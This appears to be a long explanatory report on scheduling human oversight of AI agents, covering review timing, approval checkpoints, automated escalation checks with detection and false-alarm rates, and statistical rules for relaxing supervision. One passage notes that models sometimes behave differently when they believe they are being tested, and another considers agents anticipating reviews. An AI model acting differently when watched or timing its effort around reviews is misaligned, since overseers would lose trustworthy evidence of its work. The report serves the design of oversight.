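Any three reviews were better than none. For the text, the timing of the reviews made no detectable difference to quality, since the five scores lie within 0.2 points of each other. For the pages, the two bunched schedules did worst. Luo and Ding describe the late bunch as the worst of the five, but the early bunch scored lower in their results. The 1, 3, 6 and 2, 5, 8 schedules scored too close together to rank. On quality, the experiments therefore give more support to spreading reviews out than to holding them early.

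They also barely test the theorem, because only the 7, 8, 9 schedule violates it. Luo and Ding present 2, 5, 8 as the uniform alternative to their principle, but its gaps of 2, 3 and 3 never shrink, so it satisfies the theorem too.

The differences in reviewing effort are clearer. On the text, reviews bunched late required three and a half times as much reading as reviews bunched early, for about the same quality, but largely because every review counts the whole draft as reading. For the pages, effort is just the sum of the stage numbers rather than a measurement, so late reviews were bound to score higher.

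As a further check, Luo and Ding show that their algorithm can produce the best-scoring schedule for each task, but they chose κ and η to get this result instead of measuring them. The text schedule requires a κ of at most 0.31 and the page schedule requires at least 0.67, which would mean that reviews corrected far more of the error in the text than in the page. Yet reviews raised the text scores by only about one point and the page scores by up to three, so the match is weak evidence for the model.

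Human reviewers could change the results in either direction. In the text experiment, the reviewer and the judge were the same model with the same reference text, so the feedback probably matched the scoring unusually well. On the other hand, people, unlike a simulated reviewer, may skim a long draft, which would make late reviews less effective.

### If the reviewer reads only what is new

In the model, the user re-reads everything at each review, but only the first review of a stage reduces its error. A user in that position would save time by reading only the new stages.

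The work a review takes would then depend on the number of stages since the previous review instead of the length of the draft. Adding a stage to any reviewed gap of d stages adds κ(d + 1) + η, so the best schedule spaces the reviews evenly. Both sets of values from the worked examples now give the same schedule, with reviews after stages 3, 6 and 9.

Most stages of the research report produce a separate deliverable, so a reviewer who has approved the extracted data can take it as given when reviewing the analysis. Skipping approved material is riskier in a long text or a codebase, because a new part can contradict an old one and the agent may have changed approved work while revising.

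Re-reading also gives reviewers another chance to catch errors they missed, a benefit the model leaves out. This favours late reviews, which cover more of the work.

Emadi (2026) also arrives at even spacing in *The Critical Horizon*, but by studying how to tell from a final result which stage went wrong. Each later stage obscures the evidence, and a checkpoint makes it clear again. If every stage obscures it equally, even spacing minimizes the number of runs needed to judge the hardest stage. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closer together where evidence is lost fastest. In the research report, the analysis reduces a whole table to a few estimates, which makes a wrong figure much harder to spot. That is a good reason to review the data just before the analysis.

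### When errors start and when they show

It is plausible that error grows with distance from the last review, as the algorithm assumes. If each stage has a 5% chance of introducing a serious error, the chance that the work done since a clean review contains one is 5% after one stage, 10% after two and 14% after three, which is close to the algorithm's straight line.

The length of the whole task matters as well as distance. In Ruiqi Zhao's experiments, models made more errors on the same steps when those steps were part of a longer task.

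Studies of failed runs give a reason for early review that the model does not include. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, mostly built on models from 2025. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown some outward sign of trouble. A person might still have rescued a run after step 12, but there would have been more work to redo. A review at step 10 would often come in time if the reviewer checked the agent's assumptions, because the results may still look fine at that point.

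Some errors can't be recognized as soon as they occur. Wang and colleagues found evidence against the error in 68 of their 95 failed runs, but that evidence was already present when the error occurred in only 32 of them. In the other 36, it appeared later, so an immediate reviewer would have had less evidence to judge by. For example, an agent might copy a misprinted figure and find the correction only while checking citations.

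An agent's misunderstanding of the user can also stay hidden early in a task. In *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of prompts that differed in one fact about the user. They scored how clearly each agent's work leaned towards the user described in its prompt, with 1 for a consistent difference and 0 for none. The final recommendations averaged 0.83, but the search and reading requests averaged only 0.15. A reviewer checking the source search would therefore see much the same work whichever user the agent had in mind. These averages exclude many pairs that the AI evaluators couldn't classify, including over a third of the final reports.

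The same result qualifies the model's central premise. Although the agents received no further guidance, what they had learned about the user at the start still shaped the final report. Agents seem to retain the user's stated intent fairly well through a long unsupervised run. The growing error in the model concerns intent the user hasn't stated, and a fuller brief can reduce that error without any review.

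### Plan review as the limiting case

As the burden of reading grows relative to that of errors, the gap before the first review shrinks to its minimum of one stage. In the research report, stage one is the plan, so plan review is the earliest possible review. The user has the least to read, and the agent has built nothing it would have to redo. The user could act earlier only by improving the brief.

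Plans have another advantage that the model doesn't include. A plan describes all the later stages, so one correction to it can change every one of them. *IDRBench* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. It let research agents ask for feedback at only one phase of the work and measured how closely their reports matched a target report, on a 100-point scale. A language model that could see the target answered the agents' questions.

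| Feedback during | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| No phase | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| Planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| Research | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| Writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| All three | 78.4 | 63.2 |

Planning was the best single phase for feedback with both models, even though the agents could ask three times during research and only once during planning. Feedback during planning alone produced about 90% of the full gain for Llama but less than half for Gemini, so one early review doesn't always make the others redundant. The comparison covers only 30 tasks, and similarity to a target is weak evidence that the facts are right.

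How quickly feedback loses its value depends on what information the agent is missing. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task's instructions and supplied it partway through the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% of the run | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
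|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks: goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool-use tasks: input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair: goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair: input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On the short tasks, learning the goal halfway through was hardly better than never learning it. In code repair, even very late information helped, presumably because an agent can still rewrite code. The code repair result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and timing made no reliable difference on a third set of tasks, where the agents rarely succeeded. Still, earlier was generally better, and the plan for the research report comes exactly 10% of the way through the task.

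Agents may not ask that early on their own. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through the task on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 first asked about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may ask earlier, but a scheduled plan review happens whether or not the agent asks.

An outline can play the same role for a single stage. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people brief AI systems on long projects, suggests that an agent writing a literature review should check in once it has an outline. At that point the user can still move or drop a section without discarding any text.

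Reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes later, such as copying a figure from the wrong column, and people often miss technical flaws in the plan itself.

### When a late review is necessary

Both worked schedules put the last review after stage 8, so the citation check and the final edit would reach the client unreviewed. This is reasonable in the model because those stages follow soon after a review and should contain little error, but few teams would accept it for an important report. Luo and Ding suggest fixing the last review at the end and spacing the others before it. With that change, the two schedules place reviews after stages 3, 6 and 10 and after stages 1, 4 and 10, and the loss rises by 10% and 12% respectively.

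The theorem may not hold when errors at some stages do more harm than others, because the model counts them all equally. If an error in the final edit does 20 times as much harm because the report then goes to the client, the best schedule for κ = 0.3 and η = 0.85 changes from 1, 3, 8 to 3, 9, 10. The gaps are now 3, 6 and 1, so the last is shorter than the one before it. The agent gets fresh guidance just before the final edit, and someone checks the result before it goes to the client.

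Irreversible actions, such as emailing a source paper's author, still need approval beforehand, wherever they fall in the task.

The content of a stage can also be a reason to break the rule. The four reviews chosen earlier for the research report follow the plan (stage 1), data extraction (stage 4), analysis (stage 6) and final edit (stage 10). Their gaps of 1, 3, 2 and 4 stages break the rule. Moving the second review from stage 4 to stage 3 would satisfy it and save some reading. But the reviewer would then see the list of screened papers instead of the extracted data, and a figure taken from the wrong column would go into the analysis unchecked.

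## What should start a review: a timetable, an event or chance

A timetable starts a review at a set point whatever the agent has done, so it can't stop the agent from sending a confidential email halfway through data extraction. An event starts a review when something specific happens, such as an irreversible action, a high-stakes decision, an unusual result or a request from the agent. Chance starts a review when a random draw picks a piece of work.

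| Trigger | Example | What reviewers learn | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable | The end of data extraction in every report | How the same stage turns out each time, which makes reports comparable | Damage done between reviews |
| Event | The agent is about to send an email | Whether this particular case is a problem | Errors that set off no alarm |
| Chance | One of the week's five reports | How often all work contains errors, including work that looks fine | Errors in the reports not drawn |

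The trigger also affects how good the agent appears to be. Suppose 40 of 100 reports contain a serious error, and an automated check flags 20, 15 of which are flawed. A team that reviews only the flagged reports sees an error rate of 75% and never learns about the other 25 flawed ones. If the team instead reviews 20 of the 100 at random, it finds about eight flawed reports, which suggests a rate of 40%, but about 32 flawed reports go out unreviewed. The team could also review all 20 flagged reports and a random ten of the 80 unflagged ones. About three of those ten would be flawed, which would show that the check misses many flawed reports.

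### Events that official guidance singles out

Governments have begun to describe the events that should wait for a person's approval. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, already asked organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists four kinds:

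- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's remit or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

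For the research report, a client might limit spending on paid databases. The harness can recognise a payment or an outgoing email from the type of action. Atypical behaviour is harder to recognise because defining it requires a record of normal behaviour. If the agent usually rejects about half of the papers at screening, a run that rejects 90% could start a review. But a mistake the agent makes in every report would look normal.

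Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) recommends prior approval for high-impact actions, and checkpoints wherever errors would have serious consequences, such as before a system reset or the deletion of critical records. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. But it also recommends default settings that make agents stop and escalate when uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can add reviews but can't remove any.

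Approvals can also vary in how long they last. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. By default, it can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the system can require approval again. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has a person approve the shortlist and the final selection each time because every hiring decision has high stakes.

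IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. It suggests tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond, to find out whether approvals still work. Neither figure shows whether reviewers catch bad requests, so seeded checks are still necessary.

### Automated checks that escalate to a person

An automated check can look at all the work first and send only the suspicious part to a person. Let p be the share of work that is faulty, r the share of faulty work that the check flags (its detection rate), and f the share of sound work that it flags by mistake (its false alarm rate). Then

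share escalated to a person = p r + (1 − p) f

share that is faulty and escapes = p(1 − r).

In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured r and f for three AI checks on programming tasks. They planted errors in the agents' intermediate work and compared the results with runs without planted errors. One check was Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers and writes no text. In their full system, a language model then reviewed whatever Jev flagged. For the research report, suppose a person does this second review.

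Jev flagged 91.33% of the runs with planted errors and 6.67% of the others. If 5% of stage deliverables are faulty, the share escalated is 0.05 × 0.9133 + 0.95 × 0.0667 ≈ 10.9%, and the share that is faulty but not flagged is 0.05 × 0.0867 ≈ 0.4%. The table gives the results for 1,000 deliverables, or 100 reports.

| Check | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Escalated | Faulty among those | Faulty and escaped |
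|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.33% | 6.67% | 109 | 46 | 4 |
| Large language model | 92.00% | 5.33% | 97 | 46 | 4 |
| Small language model | 44.67% | 0.67% | 29 | 22 | 28 |

The small model lets through about seven times as many faulty deliverables as the other two checks. A busy reviewer might still think it the best of the three, because it escalates little and three quarters of its alarms are real.

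These rates may not carry over to other work. Planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. The agents also got about 15% of the programming tasks wrong when nobody had planted an error, so some of the "false" alarms may have been correct.

As an agent improves, a larger share of alarms are false. If 1% of deliverables were faulty instead of 5%, Jev would still escalate 7.5% of them, but only about one alarm in eight would be real. False alarms add to approval fatigue, so a better agent needs a check with a lower false alarm rate.

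The reviewer can also miss faults. If they catch a share d of the faulty work they receive, the share of all deliverables that remains faulty is p(1 − rd). With Jev's rates and d = 40%, about 32 of the 1,000 deliverables would still contain a fault after review. The automated check would have missed four of these and the reviewer 27 or 28. A better check would therefore help very little until the human reviews improved.

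Escalation can still save a lot of time. At 20 minutes per escalated deliverable, reviewers would spend an average of 22 minutes per report, and about 28% of reports would go out with a serious error. Reviewing four fixed stages with the same 40% detection probability would take 80 minutes per report, and 26% would go out with a serious error. The comparison assumes that Jev would judge a list of screened papers as well as it judges code, which nobody has shown.

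### How well agents judge when to ask for help

An agent's own request can bring in a person at the moment the agent lacks something it needs. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success and hands over when this is expected to pay off. In the simplest case, let b be that chance, h the chance of success with help, V the value of success and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask if

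b < h − c/V.

Suppose help raises the chance of a correct stage to 90%, a correct stage is worth 120 minutes of work and asking takes 12 minutes. The agent should ask whenever its chance of getting the stage right alone is below 80%. If the true chance is 60% but the agent estimates it at 90%, it carries on without help. The paper finds that the method depends on well-calibrated estimates and leaves open whether today's language models provide them. In the paper, the agent hands over to a stronger model, but the same problem arises when the helper is a person.

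Agents tested in early 2026 were poor at noticing what they didn't know. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 database and coding tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing information only when asked about one of these gaps. An agent succeeded at a task if at least one of its three attempts worked.

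| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Gaps asked about | Code: full information | Code: must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

Success fell partly because the tasks are designed so that one unresolved gap is enough to fail. An agent with a 61% chance of noticing each gap would notice all four of a task's gaps only 14% of the time, if the gaps were independent. The share of gaps that agents asked about is therefore a better guide to other work. On the coding tasks, it never exceeded 36%. Many questions were also wasted, as only 26% to 57% of them concerned a real gap, depending on the model and task.

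A plan review won't reveal all of these gaps. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks before seeing the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. Similarly, an agent extracting turnover figures might not discover until stage four that some papers count retirements and others don't. Whoever approves the plan therefore has to be available to answer questions afterward.

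Agents do better at recognising an obstacle that produces an error message, although they are slow to stop. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight model configurations software repair tasks and introduced obstacles such as a read-only folder. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what evidence would show that the agent couldn't continue alone. Where only outside help could solve the problem, the agent gathered this evidence in 98.6% of runs. In 33.5% of the runs, it kept working until it used up its 80-step budget, although the evidence was typically complete after seven or eight steps.

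Giving the agent an explicit tool for asking a person, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of exhausted budgets from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led to a few requests about temporary faults that a retry would have fixed. For one model that rarely used the tool, Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues added ordinary software that recognised the pattern of evidence and prompted the agent to review its remaining work. The share of tasks the model completed once the obstacle was gone rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

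A request also has to give the person enough information to help. The agents almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their requests only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. A form with a required field for each of these items would be easy to try.

Newer agents may ask more. *SWE-Journey* (2026) tested models in long coding conversations with vague requests, and most asked the user for input in fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 and Hy4-preview asked often and were better at working out what the user wanted, though other differences between the models could explain this. The harness, which is the software around the model, could matter too. Trinh, Luu and colleagues note in a follow-up that the original HiL-Bench results came from a single harness, and that many others have appeared since.

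A team should therefore make it easy for agents to ask but keep the scheduled reviews, since silence doesn't mean that all is well.

### Intervals that adapt to the last review

A schedule can also respond to what the last review found. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, combine a timetable of this kind with the agent's own requests. A review starts when the agent asks for one or when L steps have passed since the last review. The reviewer, which is a language model, then either sends the agent back to an earlier point or lets it continue. If the agent continues, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next review as a number ρ between 0 and 1, and the next interval is

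L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min).

With the default limits of four and eight steps, an urgency of 0 gives an interval of eight steps, 0.5 gives six and 1 gives four. For the research report, the limits might be one and four stages. If the reviewer of the plan rates the urgency at one third, the next review comes three stages later, after data extraction. If the extracted data look doubtful and the reviewer rates the urgency at 1, the next review comes one stage later, after cleaning.

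When the reviewer sends the agent back, the system restores the agent's working record and environment to an earlier state. It keeps a separate list of lessons from the abandoned attempt, so the agent is less likely to repeat the mistake.

Yu and colleagues compared several triggers on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, with DeepSeek-V3 as both agent and reviewer.

| What starts a review | Tasks completed | Reviews per task | Times sent back per task |
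|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's request only | 73.43% | 3.68 | 0.86 |
| Fixed interval only | 74.54% | 6.05 | 0.51 |
| Adaptive interval only | 72.32% | 6.13 | 0.54 |
| Request or fixed interval | 69.00% | 7.79 | 1.17 |
| Request or adaptive interval | 76.75% | 7.08 | 0.92 |

The same agent completed 67.89% of the tasks without any of this. The full method did best, beating the combination of requests and fixed intervals by almost eight points with fewer reviews. Yu and colleagues conclude that adaptive timing makes interventions better timed rather than more frequent.

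The evidence for the adaptive rule is weaker than that comparison suggests. Without the agent's requests, adaptive intervals did slightly worse than fixed ones. The percentages all fit a test of 271 tasks. If that was the number, the full method completed only six more tasks than the fixed interval alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Oddly, adding the agent's requests helped with adaptive intervals but hurt with fixed ones.

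Reviewing only at the agent's request (first row) took about half as many reviews as the full method, and the completion rate was 3.3 percentage points lower. Yu and colleagues' reviewer is a model, which doesn't get tired or have other work to do. A team whose staff do the reviews might well accept the lower completion rate in exchange for fewer reviews.

An adaptive interval can help only if the result of the last review helps predict errors in later stages. If every stage of every report had the same independent 5% error rate, an error in one stage would not make another more likely. With the earlier even mix of easy and hard reports (1% and 9% error rates per stage), one error makes it 90% likely that the report is hard. The expected error rate for the next stage rises from 5% to 8.2%, and the best interval under the square-root rule falls from 3.7 stages to 2.9. Three clean stages lower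 the expected rate only to 4.5% and lengthen the interval to 3.9. An error should therefore shorten the interval much more than a clean review should lengthen it.

### Timetable or chance: the economic theory

If the people or firms under review know when an inspection will come, they can prepare for it. Economists have worked out when an inspector should therefore be unpredictable. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, model a regulator that inspects a firm, based on these premises:

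- The firm's quality is high or low and changes at random times. Effort makes a change for the better more likely and a change for the worse less likely.
- Effort costs the firm money, and the regulator can't observe it.
- The regulator learns the firm's quality only by inspecting. Each inspection has a cost, is always accurate and has a public result.
- The firm earns more when the public believes that its quality is high. There are no fines.
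- The regulator commits to an inspection policy in advance and wants the firm to make full effort all the time.
- The regulator may also value the information itself, because it leads to better decisions.

If information is the main aim, inspections at regular intervals are best. Right after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality, so another inspection would reveal almost nothing. As time passes, the quality may change, and inspecting again becomes more useful. A random schedule would waste some inspections by placing them too close together.

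If the main aim is to motivate effort, inspections should be random and equally likely at every moment. A firm that knows the date can work hard just beforehand and relax afterwards, which the paper calls "window dressing". A constant chance of inspection keeps the incentive equally strong throughout and requires the fewest inspections.

When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed timing with random inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and the rest at random, at a constant rate.

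Suppose a team can review one report in five. On a timetable, it reviews every fifth report, so whoever prepares the reports knows which four won't be reviewed. With a random draw, each report has a 20% chance of review, but there is an 11% chance that the team reviews none of the next ten. In a simplified version of the combined policy, the team could skip two reports after each review and then review each one with a probability of one third. It would still review one report in five on average, and the chance of ten in a row without a review would fall to 4%. However, whoever prepares the reports could predict that the two after each review would be skipped.

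The advantage of random inspection depends on what an inspection reveals. In the model by Varas and colleagues, it reveals current quality, and a firm's best choice today doesn't depend on whether it made an effort yesterday. A related economic model makes different assumptions. A worker secretly works or shirks on a project, shirking may leave permanent evidence, and an inspection that finds this evidence ends the project. A breakthrough or a breakdown also ends the project, and work makes a breakthrough more likely and a breakdown less likely.

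In this second model, the best schedule depends on the task. If work mainly brings breakthroughs, as in a start-up developing a new product, periodic inspections are best. A worker who shirks delays the breakthrough and expects the project to last longer, so an inspection at a known future date is a strong deterrent. If work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in a bank managing its risks, a shirker may expect the project to collapse before a distant inspection, so inspections that could come at any moment deter better.

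If work affects neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns, periodic and random inspections do equally well. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, a second inspection soon after a clean one is unlikely to find anything new, which favours spacing inspections out. Periodic inspections then remain best for breakthrough tasks, and become best for maintenance tasks where work does little to prevent breakdowns. Where work does a lot to prevent them, the best policy is again an inspection-free period followed by random checks.

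### When the theory applies to AI agents

The incentive argument for random reviews applies to an AI agent only if the agent can anticipate a review and behaves differently as a result. Su (2026) states in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that a rational agent's best action stays the same if an incentive doesn't change what the agent can do, what it gains or what it believes. One example is a bonus that is mentioned in the prompt but never affects the agent's resources.

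Su also ran a small experiment with two models, 60 tasks that a computer could check and 240 runs. Prompts about incentives had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62, so chance could easily explain the difference), though a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Giving the agent more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That gain comes from greater ability rather than effort. Su didn't tell the agents when a review would come, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about review schedules.

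An agent can't save its effort for reviews if it starts each report with no memory of past reviews, no information about the next one and nothing to gain from passing. The choice between a timetable and chance should then depend on what the team wants to learn. Reviews still provide information, because the quality of the agent's work can change even when its effort doesn't. For example, a new version of the underlying model can change the quality, which makes it a better reason to review than the passing of another week.

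The timing of reviews may affect how an agent behaves if it remembers earlier reviews, can see the schedule or has learned from rewards based on reviews, since models sometimes behave differently when they believe that someone is testing them.

The people around the agent can anticipate reviews. A supplier whose contract depends on a monthly audit, or an employee whose manager reads their agent-written reports every Friday, has a reason to take extra care with the work that will be reviewed. The economic theory was developed for this kind of problem, and it favours reviews at unpredictable times even if the agent itself is indifferent to the schedule.

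Random selection also has a statistical advantage that doesn't depend on incentives. If the team always reviews Friday's report and the hardest requests arrive on Mondays, it will underestimate the error rate. The Friday audit described earlier avoids this by choosing a report at random. The audit happens at a predictable time, but nobody knows which report it will cover until the work is done.

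## How much evidence justifies less supervision

If the Friday audit finds nothing wrong for several months, the team will want to review less. At some point it should, because it is spending time on reviews that find nothing. But a run of clean reviews is weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the reviewers miss errors.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent's error rate is p and reviewers find every error, the chance that n independent reviews all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

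(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If reviewers find only a share q of errors, a review turns up an error with probability pq, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(nq).

| Clean reviews | Bound if reviewers find every error | If they find 40% | If they find 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 12.5% | 37% |
| 100 | 3% | 7.5% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
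| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.75% | 2.2% |

The last column uses the detection rate of Anthropic's testers, so it applies to permission requests rather than deliverables. If someone with that detection rate approves 300 commands and notices nothing wrong, the approvals alone can't rule out that 7% of the commands were dangerous.

Splitting the work into smaller units produces more reviews but no stronger evidence that whole reports are sound. If a team reviews all ten stages of 30 reports and finds no errors, it has 300 clean stage reviews, which put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate per stage. At that rate, almost 10% of reports would still be flawed. Counting the same work as 30 clean reports also puts an upper limit of about 10% on the share of flawed reports.

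The bound also assumes that the team reviewed everything or chose what to review at random. The share of work it reviewed hardly matters. The International Organization for Standardization's guide *Sampling procedures* (1995) explains that the information in a sample depends on its absolute size. A company that reviews 60 of its 6,000 reports learns about as much about its agent's error rate as a company that reviews all 60 of its reports.

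Insisting on a perfect record would exclude many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 reviews without an error. The team can tolerate a few errors if it does more reviews. One error in 475 reviews supports the same 1% bound as none in 300. But the team has to fix the number of reviews in advance, because even a poor agent will eventually produce a long clean run if the team keeps restarting the count.

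### When reviews no longer pay for themselves

Whether a 1% error rate is low enough depends on how much harm an error does. Let c be the cost of a review and L the extra cost of an error that escapes. A review saves pqL on average, so it is worth doing if pqL is greater than c. After n clean reviews, pq is at most about 3/n. Even at that upper bound, further reviews cost more than they save once

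n > 3L/c.

If a review takes 20 minutes and an escaped error takes 20 hours to fix, the team needs 180 clean reviews to justify less supervision. At five reports a week, a team that checks every data extraction would reach that number in 36 weeks. Outgoing email requires far more evidence. If an approval takes two minutes and leaking a confidential file does 500 hours' worth of damage, the team would need 45,000 clean approvals, which would take 15,000 reports even with three emails per report.

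The detection probability cancels out of the formula because reviewers who miss more errors provide weaker evidence, but their reviews are also worth less. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, 180 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of 12%. Under the formula, stopping these reviews is still the right choice, but only because they find so few errors, so the team should improve its reviews rather than trust the agent.

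Reviews also show whether the agent has become worse, but the formula does not count this benefit. The formula is therefore a better guide to when to reduce reviews than to when to stop them.

### Updating an estimate with each review

The 3/n bound does not account for earlier experience with the agent, but a team usually has some. Bayesian updating combines that experience with new reviews. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, uses the Beta distribution for this. The distribution uses two numbers to describe what is known about a rate. For an error rate, these work like counts of errors and clean results.

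Suppose the team starts as if it had already seen 1 error and 19 clean stages. The estimated error rate is then 1/20 = 5%. Each new error adds one to the first number, and each new clean stage adds one to the second.

| Evidence so far | Errors, clean results | Estimated error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reviews | 1, 19 | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| 30 clean stages | 1, 49 | 2.0% | 5.9% |
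| Then one error | 2, 49 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| Then 70 clean stages | 2, 119 | 1.7% | 3.9% |

One error almost doubles the estimate, and it takes 49 more clean stages to bring it back to 2%. If reviewers catch only a fraction q of errors, a rough correction is to count each clean review as q of a review. With 40% detection, the first 30 clean stages would add only 12 to the second number and lower the estimate to 3.1% instead of 2%.

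### Deciding as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed number of reviews can be wasteful when the answer is obvious early, or too small to give an answer. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that must succeed in at least 85% of trials. If it succeeds in 90% of them, the result is still inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials, and the agent passes only after 200.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses by keeping a running score and stops when the score reaches either of two limits, so the number of trials doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In another of Bhardwaj's examples, a sound agent succeeds in 90% of trials and one that has regressed succeeds in 80%. The tolerated error rates are 5% for failing a sound agent and 10% for passing a regressed one.

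- A success changes the score by ln(0.8/0.9) = −0.118.
- A failure changes it by ln(0.2/0.1) = +0.693.
- The agent passes if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.
- It fails if the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89.

Twenty successes in a row are enough to pass, and one failure cancels about six successes. Bhardwaj says the test takes about 52 trials on average for a sound agent and 34 for a regressed one. The 34 seems to be a mistake, because the paper's formulas give about 54 trials in both cases. For a sound agent, the final score averages −1.99 and each trial changes it by −0.0367 on average, so the test takes 1.99/0.0367 ≈ 54 trials. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 100 trials. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would pass Bhardwaj's test after about 21 trials.

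The team could use the same test to decide when to review the research agent less. Suppose it would relax reviews at an error rate of 1% per stage but not at 5%, and accepts a 5% chance of relaxing them for the worse agent and a 10% chance of not relaxing them for the better one. Then 71 clean stages in a row are enough to relax reviews, and each error cancels 39 clean stages. On average, the test takes roughly 100 stage reviews (ten fully reviewed reports) for the 1% agent and roughly 50 for the 5% agent.

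This also depends on reviewers finding the errors. If they catch only 40%, an agent with a 5% error rate appears to have a 2% rate and would pass about two times in three. To correct for this, the team would have to test an observed rate of 0.4% against one of 2%, which would raise the shortest clean run that passes from 71 stages to 179.

### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Wald's test ends with a single decision, but the agent keeps working afterwards. Factories have the same problem with goods on a production line, and H. F. Dodge's plan CSP-1 addresses it by adjusting the amount of inspection to the record of defects. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the procedure. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction f of the items, and goes back to checking every item at the first defect.

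The long-run share of items reviewed follows from the average lengths of the two phases. Let Q = (1 − p)ⁱ be the chance that i items in a row are clean.

1. Full review starts a new attempt at a clean run after each error, and each attempt succeeds with probability Q. The phase therefore contains (1 − Q)/Q errors on average. Since errors occur at a rate of p per item, it lasts u = (1 − Q)/(pQ) items.
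2. Partial review ends when a reviewed item contains an error. This happens with probability fp per item, so the phase lasts v = 1/(fp) items on average.
3. Reviewers check all u items in the first phase and fv items in the second, so the share reviewed is

F = (u + fv)/(u + v) = f/(f + (1 − f)Q).

With i = 50 and f = 0.1, the plan gives these results:

| Error rate | Average length of full review | Average length of partial review | Share reviewed | Share of all items that go out with an error |
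|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57 items | 2,000 items | 12.5% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 240 | 200 | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.4% |

Review increases with the agent's error rate without anyone having to estimate that rate. If reviewers find and fix every error in the items they review, the share of items that go out with an error stays at or below 2.2% in the long run, whatever the agent's error rate. That share is highest when the agent's error rate is about 4%, which is low enough for the agent to qualify for partial review fairly often.

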